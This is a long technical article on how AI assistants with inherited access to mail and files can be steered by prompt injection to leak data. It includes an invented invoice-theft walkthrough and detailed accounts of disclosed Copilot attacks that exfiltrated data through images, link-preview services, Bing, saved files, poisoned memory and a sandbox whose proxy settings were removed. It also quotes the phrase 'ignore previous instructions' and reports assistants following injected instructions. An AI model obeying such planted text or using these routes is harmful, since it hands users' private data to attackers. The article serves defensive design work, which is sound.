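# Authorisation for AI assistants with broad access to user data: narrowing permissions and controlling what leaves

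## How an assistant comes to hold a user's data, and how injected text can use it

An AI assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. With access to a user's data, it can open their mail, files and calendar, fetch web pages and, in many products, send messages or change records. Authorisation covers the rules on what the assistant may read and do for the user, and the checks that enforce those rules. Assistants usually start with inherited access, which lets them reach everything the user can. This suits users, who seldom know in advance which message or file holds the answer they want. It also means that an outsider who gets the assistant to read their text, for instance by emailing the user, may be able to use the user's access to harm them.

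### From login to tool call

A connector is a link that lets an assistant read or act in another service, such as a mailbox or file store, on the user's account. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, the user picks an app, signs in to the account with its provider (such as Google or Microsoft), reviews the permissions ChatGPT requests, and approves them. The user can't approve only some of an app's permissions, so the only way to grant less is to connect fewer apps. For example, a user who leaves a Google permission unticked gets an error message and has to go back and select them all.

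Providers express these permissions as scopes, which are named bundles such as "read mail". A scope can be broad. The technology news site Notebookcheck reported that ChatGPT's Gmail connection uses one called gmail.modify, which Google's developer documentation describes as "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account". Microsoft divides its permissions more finely. OpenAI's *Outlook email and calendar app for ChatGPT* lists separate scopes for reading, changing and sending mail, and others for contacts, mailbox settings and shared mailboxes. Neither provider's entry includes a scope for one supplier's messages, which matters when a designer wants to limit access to what a single task needs.

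Once the user approves, the provider issues an access token, a string of characters that the assistant's operator stores and sends with each later request. The provider checks the token and its scopes, and does not need the user to be present or to enter a password. Access tokens usually expire after about an hour. The operator can then use a second, longer-lived token to get a new one, which the offline_access entry on the Outlook list permits.

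OpenAI states that, through an individual Google connection, ChatGPT can reach only content available to the connected account. This keeps the assistant out of a colleague's private files but does not limit how much of the user's own material one request can access. Eligible users can also set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, so the assistant may process a message before anyone has read it.

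The model has no connection to the mailbox. The operator's software sends it the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. One tool might search mail and another send a message to a given address. The model outputs text, and when that text has the form of a tool call, the software acts on it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) traces this step through the public source code of LangChain, a framework for building such assistants. ("Capability gates" are the lists of tools that a framework exposes to a model.) The software looks up the tool's name in a table, in common cases checks that the arguments have the right shape, and runs the tool. The result, perhaps the full text of an email, goes back into the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer for the user.

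By default, no step in that path checks whether the user would accept the address or account number in the arguments. Products can ask the user for approval before making the call. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from asking before every read to allowing all actions. These settings control when ChatGPT asks, but they don't change the scopes the provider granted to the token.

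### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, by analogy with an older attack on databases. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many people now use it for jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model directly into producing something embarrassing. Developers who think prompt injection means getting a chatbot to give a recipe for napalm tend to regard it as the model vendor's problem, although an outsider may use it to steal their own users' data.

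The older attack is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page. A carelessly written program inserts that text into its own command, and the database runs the result. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database can never interpret the text as a command.

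David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in its December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that LLMs offer no place to apply such a cure. A model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. In his example, a recruiter uses a tool to score CVs, and a candidate adds hidden text ordering it to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The score may change accordingly, because the model uses the order, like the rest of the text, to predict what comes next.

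Developers can mark which parts of the input are data, train models to give instructions priority, or scan for known attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. He recommends some of them because they make a successful attack less likely, though they cannot rule one out. Willison makes the same point, noting that a model's output varies from run to run and that a malicious instruction can be worded in endless ways.

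This argument rests on how current models work. It shows that nobody can currently guarantee that an injected instruction will fail, so David C advises designers to assess the harm as though the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. The argument does not show that injection often succeeds against any particular model, and he is tentative even about the long run, writing that full mitigation "may never" come.

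### The confused deputy

Security engineers met a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, was stored in a directory named SYSX. Engineers gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive optional debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing information.

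A confused deputy is a program with legitimate permissions that someone without them tricks into using them on their behalf. Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found each inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some people had good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and the list would need constant updating. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler switch between its own authority and its user's, but then found applications that needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

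He concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources and could not express which one it was using. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for permission that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Unix file permissions work like this. When a program asks to open a file, whether the request succeeds does not depend on what the file is for.

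From the model's side, an assistant's access token works the same way. The model outputs a call, the software attaches the token, and the provider confirms that the token covers the operation. None of these steps records whether the call serves the user's request or an instruction hidden in an email. Mellafe Zuvic describes the model in this position as an untrusted parser, and a framework that runs any well-formed call in effect lets the model decide what is authorised. The Tymshare case is similar, but Hardy's compiler mixed two sources of authority, whereas an assistant typically has only the user's authority and mixes two sources of instruction. Miller and colleagues give a more general account that fits both cases, in which one party supplies the authorisation and a different party names the resource.

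Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. Under Hardy's design, the compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each user would give it another for the debugging output. Users would no longer pass file names, and a user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write to it. An assistant could work the same way, receiving a request together with a capability for one supplier's correspondence. Injected text could then mention the user's bank statements, but the assistant would have no capability to open them. An ordinary access token is also hard to forge, but it covers a whole mailbox.

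The remedy may not carry over completely to a model. In their account of the compiler, Miller and colleagues note that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confusion but does not guarantee it, because a program must still use each capability for its intended purpose. A program that tries every capability it holds is as exposed as before. Similarly, planted text may steer a model that holds two capabilities into using either for the wrong end. David C makes the stronger claim that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, while an LLM is "inherently confusable". Capabilities limit what a confused model can reach, but they do not prevent the confusion.

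Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles, two of which apply directly to connectors. Least privilege requires every program and every user to operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, and it also reduces the number of programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. A connector with access to a whole mailbox violates this principle whenever the job needs only some of the messages.

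Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, so Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that a system needs a foolproof method of identifying the source of each request. A connector meets this requirement only in part. The provider checks each request against the token and can reliably identify the account it came from. But the source that matters is whoever wrote the words that led to the call, and the model's output does not carry that information. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to review a design carefully but does not by itself condemn it. Inherited access may therefore be defensible if something else limits the damage.

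### The lethal trifecta

A user can apply Willison's "lethal trifecta" test without knowing how any of this works. An assistant is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating outward. One connector can supply all three. Willison cites GitHub's official connector, which could read public issue reports (which anyone may file), read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) through which the private material could leave. Email is nearly as convenient for an attacker, who can reach the assistant by writing to the user. Data can leave through a tool that makes a web request, loads an image or shows a link for the user to click.

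He lists fourteen products and features, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which this kind of attack worked between April 2023 and February 2025, and three more from the weeks before he wrote, including Microsoft 365 Copilot. The list consists largely of demonstrations by security researchers, so it indicates how many products were open to the attack but not how often criminals used it. Vendors fixed almost all of the cases promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left.

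He argues that users can protect themselves only by avoiding the combination, for two reasons. First, nobody knows how to stop injection every time. Vendors of protective filters boast of catching 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent one-in-twenty chance of passing the filter, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success within fourteen attempts, and an attacker who learned from failures would need fewer. Second, a vendor can close routes only inside its own product. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to assistants, encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers, and no single supplier then sees the whole combination. Removing one of the three elements works however the model behaves, because an assistant cannot leak private data that it cannot reach or has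 no way to send out.

Removing an element of the combination can make an assistant less useful, as when a mail assistant may not read mail from strangers. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, who accepts Willison's analysis, remarks that the combination is more or less the point of an AI agent. Willison's advice, though, is for people who assemble tools that others have built, and he points developers to design methods that mitigate the risk. A designer can also remove an element for a single task or class of data, which an ordinary user of a finished product usually cannot do. David C describes the designer's options as reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and not using an LLM at all where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

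The test also covers only data theft. An assistant with no way to send data out can still delete messages or alter records on an attacker's instruction.

### The invoice case

In an invented example, an assistant can read its user's calendar, files and 40,000 emails, fetch web pages and send mail. The user asks it to find a supplier's latest invoice and confirm the payment date. The assistant needs to reply only to the user, in the chat window. But the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction, put there by the supplier or by someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox.

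1. The software sends the user's request to the model, together with the list of tools.
2. The model outputs a search for the supplier's name. The software runs the search with the user's token and returns the matching messages.
3. The model outputs a call to open the newest one. The visible part gives the invoice and the date on which payment falls due. Beneath it, in white text on a white background, is an instruction to complete the payment check by sending the user's bank statements to an outside address.
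4. The whole email, hidden text included, joins the model's input. The attack may fail at this point, since the model may disregard the instruction. If it does not, its next output is a search of the user's files for bank statements, and the user's permissions cover those files.
5. The model outputs a call to send mail, with the statements attached and the attacker's address in the recipient field. The call is well formed, the software runs it, and the mail provider accepts it because the user has every right to send mail.
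6. The model reports the correct payment date, and the user has no reason to suspect anything.

In *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, Schneier described a real demonstration of a similar attack in September 2025, just after Notion had added AI agents to its workplace software. The attacker hid white-on-white text in a PDF, instructing the agent to read a list of clients, join their names and revenue figures into one string, put the string in a web address, and run a web search for that address, so that the attacker's server would log the data. Schneier judged at the time that no agent system was secure against such attacks.

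In the invented case, the private data and the untrusted content are the two elements that are hard to remove, because the supplier's email contains both the answer and the attack. The task needs only a handful of the 40,000 messages, and it needs neither the bank statements nor the send-mail tool. Without that tool, step 5 could not happen as written. But the assistant could still fetch web pages, and the Notion attack needed only a web search to send the figures out.

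## Listing what the assistant reads and every way data can leave

Before choosing any control, a designer needs to know what data an attacker could take and how it could get out. The designer can record this in two tables, one for sources (everything whose text can reach the model) and one for sinks (the places through which data can leave). The columns cover the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, with private data and untrusted content in the source table and outward communication in the sink table. The designer then marks every path from a private source to a sink that an outsider could trigger.

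### The source table

The designer records what each source contains, how sensitive it is, and who can write to it. The sensitivity rating should be based on the item that would do the most damage if leaked, because an attacker chooses what to ask for. A mailbox full of newsletters is still highly sensitive if it also receives login codes.

It is easy to confuse the people who can write to a source with the people who can open it. Only the user can open the mailbox in the invoice case, but anyone who knows the address can add to it. Filled in for that case, the table looks like this:

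| Source | What is in it | Sensitivity | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 40,000 messages, including invoices, contracts and login codes | High | Anyone who knows the address |
| Files | Bank statements, tax records, saved attachments | High | The user, anyone who shares a folder, and whoever wrote the saved attachments |
| Calendar | Appointments, guests, meeting notes | Medium | The user and, under some settings, anyone who sends an invitation |
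| Web pages | Public material | Low | Anyone who publishes a page |
| Conversation history and memory | Earlier questions and answers, and facts kept for later chats | As high as anything the assistant has read | The user and, indirectly, the author of any text the assistant has read |

The files row shows that ownership is a poor guide to who wrote the text. If the user saves a supplier's PDF, the file belongs to the user but the supplier wrote its contents. A designer who works only from the list of connectors will leave out the bottom row.

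### The sink table

For each sink, the designer records who receives the data and whether a person has to act before the data leaves. Requiring an action gives that person a chance to notice the transfer, but a user who clicks a link may not understand what data it carries.

| Sink | Who receives the data | Does a person act first? | Could an outsider trigger a path to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | The user | Not applicable | No, the data stays with the user |
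| Send-mail tool | Whoever is in the recipient field | Only if the product asks for approval | Yes |
| Web-page fetch | Whoever runs the server at that address | No | Yes |
| Image in the reply | Whoever runs the server that hosts the image | No, the browser loads it automatically | Yes |
| Link in the reply | Whoever runs the server it points to | Yes, the user clicks | Yes, if the user clicks |

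The table has a row for images because displaying one can send data out. Many chat windows display Markdown, a plain-text format that uses punctuation to turn a web address into a link or a picture. When a reply contains a picture, the browser requests it from the given address. That address can contain stolen text, as the web address in the Notion attack did, and this works even if there is no picture at that address.

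### Marking the paths

An outsider can trigger a path if text they wrote can enter the model's input and the model can reach both the private source and the sink in the same session. The text can come from a different source than the one it targets, as when the supplier's email contained a request for bank statements from the user's files.

The invoice assistant has four private sources (mailbox, files, calendar and conversation history) and four sinks that can send data outside (mail, web fetch, images and links). Pairing each source with each sink gives sixteen paths, all of which are marked, assuming that the chat window displays images and links. The task needs none of these paths, yet twelve of them require nothing from the user beyond the original question about the invoice.

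A mark means that the path exists, not that an attack along it would succeed. Marking every possible path follows David C's advice to assess harm as though the attacker could use every tool directly. It also keeps the table stable, because a new model version may change how often injection works but not where an image request goes.

### EchoLeak: a preview service as a relay

Such a table can miss sinks. For example, between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers disclosed four sets of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants, and in at least three the data left through a Microsoft service that a designer might well have counted as internal.

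The researchers worked for companies that sell security products. Aim Security found EchoLeak, and the same team found ReLeak after Cato Networks bought the company in September 2025. Varonis found SearchLeak and CoSnitch. These firms benefit when existing protections look weak, so their broader conclusions deserve some skepticism. The evidence for the flaws is stronger, because each has an identifier in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities and Microsoft patched them all.

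EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for organisations that retrieves material from a user's mail, files and workplace chats to answer questions. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' account. The attacker sent one email and needed no account in the victim's organisation. "Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to open the email or click anything. They only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* describes a demonstration in which the victim's question mentioned a subject that the email covered.

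The attacker could make Copilot more likely to retrieve the email. The researchers who found the vulnerability wrote a long email covering many office topics, such as staff onboarding and leave, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. Anyone who can write to a source therefore has some influence over what the assistant reads from it, which is a reason to treat a mailbox as hostile even when it holds only a few hostile messages.

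Everything in the model's input was within reach. Ravia lists the chat history, details loaded in advance, such as the user's name and organisation, and whatever Copilot had fetched from the mailbox, OneDrive (Microsoft's file storage service), SharePoint (its intranet service) and Teams (its chat service).

Several protections failed. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected instructions before they reached the model, but it let the email through because the instructions read as if they were for the human recipient. Copilot removed external links from its replies, but the filter missed one Markdown link format. Copilot normally cites the messages it uses, but an instruction in the email kept it out of the citations.

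The remaining protection was a content security policy, a list sent with a web page of the domains from which the browser may load images. Microsoft's list consisted mostly of its own services, so the browser would not load an image from the attacker's server. But the list included the Teams domain, and Teams has a service that fetches external addresses to show link previews. The browser sent Teams an image request containing an address on the attacker's server, with the stolen data attached, and Teams fetched that address. The finders had already found a similar relay in SharePoint, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

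A sink table for Copilot would probably have listed images and noted that only Microsoft could receive the requests. That would have been true of the browser's request, but the data ended up elsewhere.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so users had nothing to install, and told customers that nobody had exploited it. The finders had reported it in January, and the fix was in place by 11 June (Willison, 2025). Ravia writes that, as far as the finders knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, so organisations were exposed until Microsoft fixed the flaw.

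Ravia calls the pattern an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside an organisation causes a model to use data from inside it without the user's consent. "Scope" here is unrelated to the scopes on an access token. He compares the email to a program with few rights that uses a more privileged one to reach protected files, which is the confused deputy again. He recommends Aim's own guardrails as the defence. The report presents EchoLeak as the first practical attack of its kind, whereas Willison calls it an extended variant of earlier ones. The two claims are compatible, since EchoLeak differed from the earlier attacks in needing no click. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, also treats the attack as a chain of several bypasses.

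### SearchLeak: the request arrives in a link

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which Varonis disclosed in June 2026, affected the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The victim had to click one link. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), the link pointed to a real microsoft.com address, so tools that look for suspicious domains were unlikely to flag it. Varonis wrote, in a text the Cloud Security Alliance republished, that an attacker could reach emails, security codes, calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive.

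SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes the steps. The link carried a search query specifying what to look for, which Copilot ran as if the user had typed it. As the answer streamed onto the page, the browser acted on an image tag in it. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes this to a race condition, or timing flaw, in the software that should have made the markup safe. The image address pointed to Bing's "Search by Image" feature, which the content security policy permitted. Bing then fetched the address embedded in the request from the attacker's server, which logged the data. This is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider induces a trusted server to send a request to an address the outsider chooses.

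The tables had two gaps, one in the ways data can leave and one in the sources. The policy that Ravia had published a year earlier already listed bing.com among the permitted image domains, next to the Teams domain that EchoLeak used. Anyone who had checked which of the listed services would fetch an outside address might have found Bing's feature. In the second case, the text that steered Copilot came from the address of a web page, which designers would not normally count as content the assistant reads. If an assistant accepts requests through a link, its designer needs a row for links, with "anyone who can send the user a link" in the last column.

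Microsoft fixed the flaw without requiring any action from users. The published severity ratings disagree, so they are little help in ranking it against other paths. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft labelled it critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. The news site TechRadar gave the rating as 10 out of 10.

### CoSnitch: connected accounts and poisoned memory

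CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) affected the consumer version of Copilot. According to a United Nations University account, Varonis reported it in December 2025, Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026, and this attack chain did not affect the enterprise product.

The victim again clicked one link, which opened Copilot and ran the attacker's request. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the attacker could at first reach only what the victim had shared with Copilot during their sessions. If the victim had connected other accounts, the request could also collect addresses and passwords from Gmail, documents from Google Drive and events from the calendar. Connectors therefore add entries to a source table. The flaw was in Microsoft's assistant, but a user could lose data held by Google, and Google's servers would receive ordinary requests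 with a valid token.

Copilot's own refusals were the protection that failed. Varonis's researchers arrived at a working link by talking to Copilot rather than searching the code for bugs. When Copilot declined a request, its explanation showed them what to try next.

TechRadar says the CoSnitch data went to the attackers' infrastructure but doesn't identify the sink it went through. A designer therefore can't add a specific row for that sink, and the incident is weaker evidence about sinks than the other three.

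Varonis found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when the user asked for a summary of the page. The instructions survived password changes, sign-outs and device changes. For the source table, this means the author of any page the user has ever summarised may have written to memory, and the attack can begin weeks before the session in which data leaves.

According to Microsoft's advisory, customers don't need to take any action to resolve the vulnerability. However, according to the United Nations University account, the only reliable way to clear planted instructions is to review and reset Copilot's memory by hand. A user who summarised a hostile page before the patch may therefore still have reason to check Copilot's memory.

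### ReLeak: three more ways out

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published by Cato AI Labs on 3 December 2026, discloses three zero-click ways to take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. It is a sequel to EchoLeak by the same team. All three attacks begin with an email. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the victim did not have to open the email, click a link or approve an action, and that the attacker could reach any mail, documents and financial information the victim had permission to access. As with EchoLeak, the user only had to make an ordinary request that caused Copilot to process the message.

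Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions failed again, and so did the model's own resistance. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes the researchers as saying that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one presented as a routine business requirement. Copilot "treated the retrieved content as authority over its actions" and did not ask the user before sending data out.

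**The image route (CVE-2026-124115).** Copilot put confidential text into the address of an image in its reply. The browser loaded the image through Bing, and Bing passed the request on to the attacker's server. The content security policy failed for the same reason as before, since it governs which domains the browser contacts and has no effect on what those domains contact in turn. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab, points out that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed at least one click. The resemblance suggests that the repair in June closed one way of using Bing as a relay and left others open. (TechRadar names Teams rather than Bing for this route, but the other accounts agree on Bing.)

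**The document route (CVE-2026-124132).** Copilot created a file containing a link with confidential data in its address, and saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint. A Microsoft service that processes stored files in the background then visited the link. The researchers made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. According to Antipov, the requests went out between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not the employee opened the document.

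This route is the hardest of the three to foresee from a list of tools. Saving a file to the user's own storage looks like an internal action, since nobody outside can open the file. Nothing in the conversation shows that data has left. A user watching the chat would have no chance to object, because the chat is over by the time the request goes out.

**The sandbox route (CVE-2026-78501).** Copilot can write and run Python code in an isolated environment called a sandbox. Antipov notes that Microsoft promises in its documentation that such sandboxes have no inbound or outbound traffic, but the researchers got code to connect directly to an outside server. According to TechRadar, settings inside the sandbox routed programs' traffic through an intermediary, and the researchers had Copilot remove those settings. The restriction therefore depended partly on settings that the restricted code could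 change.

This shows that sink table entries copied from documentation can be wrong. The vendor promised that the code sandbox had no network access, and a designer would have had to test it to learn otherwise. Antipov adds that assistants built with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code feature, although nobody has confirmed that the flaw extended to them.

According to Cato's timeline, reported in Infosecurity Magazine, Microsoft closed the sandbox route on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November 2026. Cato had reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so each stayed open for between four weeks and about three and a half months after Microsoft learned of it. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Microsoft applied the fixes on its own servers and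 that its advisory requires no action from customers.

Cato said it knew of no affected customers. This does not establish that there were none, because victims would not notice an attack of this kind, and Microsoft, not Cato, runs the servers that made the requests. But for EchoLeak, Microsoft itself stated that nobody had exploited the flaw.

The researchers showed that each of the three routes works alone but did not run all three together. They also used AI agents to write test prompts, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Their company sells protection, which is a reason for caution about their conclusion that Microsoft has made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. But there is good evidence for a narrower claim. Four disclosures in eighteen months reported the same weakness in how Copilot handles untrusted text, and ReLeak reached at least two sinks that EchoLeak had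 not.

### Trusted services that fetch addresses are sinks too

The services that relayed data all belonged to Microsoft and worked roughly as intended. Teams previewed a link, Bing fetched an image, and a background process examined a file. Each accepts an address from someone else and sends a request to it, so each can carry data to whoever controls that address. To fill in "who receives the data", the reviewer therefore has to follow the request past the first trusted service to the last server that sees it. An allowlist of trusted domains has the same weakness, because data can leave through any listed service that sends requests to addresses supplied by others.

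Applied to Copilot, the disclosures add these rows to the sink table:

| Sink | Who receives the data | Does a person act first? | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link-preview service | The preview service, then any server named in the request | No | EchoLeak |
| Image search | The search service, then any server named in the request | One click in SearchLeak, none in ReLeak | SearchLeak, ReLeak |
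| Background processing of saved files | The processing service, then any server linked in the file | No | ReLeak |
| Code sandbox | Any server the code manages to contact | No | ReLeak |

To find the equivalent rows for another assistant, a designer can start from its outputs instead of its tools. The outputs include the chat reply, messages, saved files, code, tool arguments and anything written to memory. For each one, the designer asks which software handles it next and whether that software opens addresses, then asks the same about whatever that software produces.

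The designer can then test the answers by putting the address of a server they control into each kind of output and watching the server's log for requests. The one-to-eight-minute delay in ReLeak means the test has to keep running well after the reply appears. A request in the log proves that a sink exists, but an empty log does not rule one out, since a service may open addresses only in certain file types or on certain days.

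In the invoice case, data could leave even if the send-mail tool could write only to the user's own address. If the user's mail service opens links to scan them for malware, a link in a message that the user never reads could deliver a line of a bank statement to the attacker's server. The tool's row should keep its mark until the designer has checked how the mail service treats links.

The table also goes out of date as the assistant gains features. Faisal observes that when Copilot gained the ability to display images, write files and run code, each ability became a new way for data to leave. The invoice assistant can read files but cannot create them, so the row for saved files does not apply yet, but it would if someone added a feature that saves the invoice summary as a document.

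## Whose permissions the assistant should act under

The invoice assistant has a long source table because it can open everything its user can. A designer should first decide whether the assistant inherits the user's access, because that decision limits what a successful injection can reach. The main alternatives to inherited access are to give the assistant its own account or to issue it a subset of the user's permissions for one task.

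| Whose permissions | What the assistant can read in the invoice case | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The user's, in full | All 40,000 emails, every file and the calendar | An injected instruction can use any of it |
| The assistant's own account | Whatever people have shared with that account | Someone with few rights gets data by asking the assistant |
| A subset of the user's, for one task | The supplier's messages | The subset is too small for the task, or still includes something sensitive |

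### The case for inheriting the user's access

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses inherited access, which Microsoft defends in its documentation. Microsoft states in its security guidance that Copilot works on the user's behalf and so can open only what the user already has permission to open. Copilot's searches of an organisation's files omit anything the user may not see. In its privacy guidance, Microsoft sets the threshold at "at least view permissions" and adds that Copilot relies on the same access controls as Microsoft's other workplace services. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that Microsoft repeated the rule when it updated its guidance in August 2026, after fixing EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

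Under this rule, users can get from Copilot only information they could have looked up themselves. An employee who cannot open the payroll folder cannot get payroll figures from Copilot.

Inheritance also keeps existing access rules in force. Many organisations stop certain departments from sharing information, set conditions on where and how people may sign in, and put sensitivity labels on documents. Microsoft says Copilot follows all of these. If the assistant had a separate set of permissions, someone would have to keep it in step with the user's, and each mismatch would either block legitimate work or expose data.

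Microsoft's third argument directly addresses injection. An attacker who takes control of Copilot "can only access data to the extent that the user has access", which Microsoft presents as a limit on the damage. Other defences are supposed to prevent the theft itself. Classifiers look for injected instructions, a person has to start or approve actions such as sending an email, and Microsoft removes ways for data to leave that Copilot does not need. On this view, a successful theft means that one of those defences had a bug, which Microsoft should fix without changing the permissions.

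Defenders of inheritance trace the other common kind of leak to files that people have shared too widely. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot. In older advice on SharePoint, it says this happens when people save sensitive files without checking who can open the folder, or share with a large group because they prefer that to naming individuals. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, from a trade site for IT staff, argues that Copilot works as designed and that organisations are wrong to treat the problem as one of AI governance. An employee who finds a salary spreadsheet through Copilot could already have opened it without Copilot. Blocking Copilot would leave the spreadsheet open to anyone who found it another way, so its permissions would still need correcting.

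This is a good argument about employees and their colleagues' files, but Microsoft still lets administrators give Copilot less access than its user has. Microsoft's guide for administrators describes a setting called Restricted Content Discovery, which hides a site from Copilot and company-wide search while people with permission can still visit it. If a sensitivity label encrypts a file, a user who has the right to view it but not to extract its text can read the file but cannot have Copilot summarise it. Microsoft therefore treats the user's permissions as a maximum that an organisation can reduce, and a designer can accept that maximum without giving the assistant all of it every time.

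### What the permission check leaves out

The rule that nobody sees more than they already could limits only what the person asking can see. Prompt injection can send the data to someone else. In the invoice case, every call is within the user's rights, but the statements still go to someone who had no right to see them.

The provider checks what the account may do, but does not know the purpose of a request or whose words prompted it. A search for bank statements looks the same to the provider whether the user wants them for an accountant or text hidden by a supplier prompted the search, so the provider has to allow both or refuse both.

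Microsoft's containment argument is correct that the user's permissions limit what the assistant can fetch. That limit is useful when the user is a temporary employee with access to one folder, but poor when the user is a finance director with broad access.

The limit also applies only within the system that enforces it. Willison's example is an email that asks the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages to an outside address and then delete them. The assistant would need only ordinary mail permissions to do this. The attacker could then use the messages to take over the user's accounts at other companies, where the mail provider's rules have no effect. The deletions would make the theft harder to notice.

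Letting an assistant inherit its user's permissions also assumes that those permissions are as safe with the assistant as with the user. Organisations give people broad access partly because they expect them to use judgement. An employee who can open 40,000 messages will not usually send out bank statements because of an instruction hidden in white text, but a model with the same access might, and it can search the whole mailbox in seconds.

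Some products let the assistant inherit the user's access with fewer controls than a connector has. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval before every action that its permission settings covered. In agent mode, where the model operates a remote web browser, they found no way to set permissions for the browser, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking. They could examine the product only from the outside, and it may have changed since. A designer who narrows a mail connector should check whether the assistant can reach the same mailbox through a browser where the user is signed in.

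### Delegation and impersonation

If the assistant acts with the user's permissions, its requests can still show that the assistant made them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a standard way to trade one access token for another and distinguishes impersonation from delegation.

Under impersonation, the program receives a token that represents only the user. In an example from Token Protocol Explorer, a site that demonstrates these exchanges, a program called Charlie asks for a token for a user called Bob. The server checks that Charlie has permission to stand in for Bob, then issues a token that does not mention Charlie. A service that receives this token cannot tell it from one that Bob obtained himself.

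Under delegation, the token also contains an "act" field, short for actor, which identifies the program. API Evangelist's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* describes how the token can record that one party is acting on behalf of another. Unlike under impersonation, a mail provider can then log the assistant's actions separately from the user's and apply stricter rules to the assistant. For instance, it could let the user send attachments to new addresses but refuse the same request from the assistant.

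Delegation is therefore the better choice, although services may not support it well. McGuinness (2026) writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, that existing standards supply the components for delegation but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. A service that ignores the field identifying the assistant will treat the assistant as the user, so the designer needs to test each service.

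However, delegation does not answer the main objection to inheritance, because the token identifies the program that made the request, not the author of the text that led to it.

### An account of the assistant's own

Some assistants work with no user present, so they may have no user's access to inherit. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* describes accounts for AI agents in Entra, the company's service for managing sign-ins and permissions. An agent can act for a user with delegated rights or hold rights of its own. Microsoft recommends using the agent's own identity for work such as monitoring and scheduled tasks, and for sending email from the agent's own mailbox.

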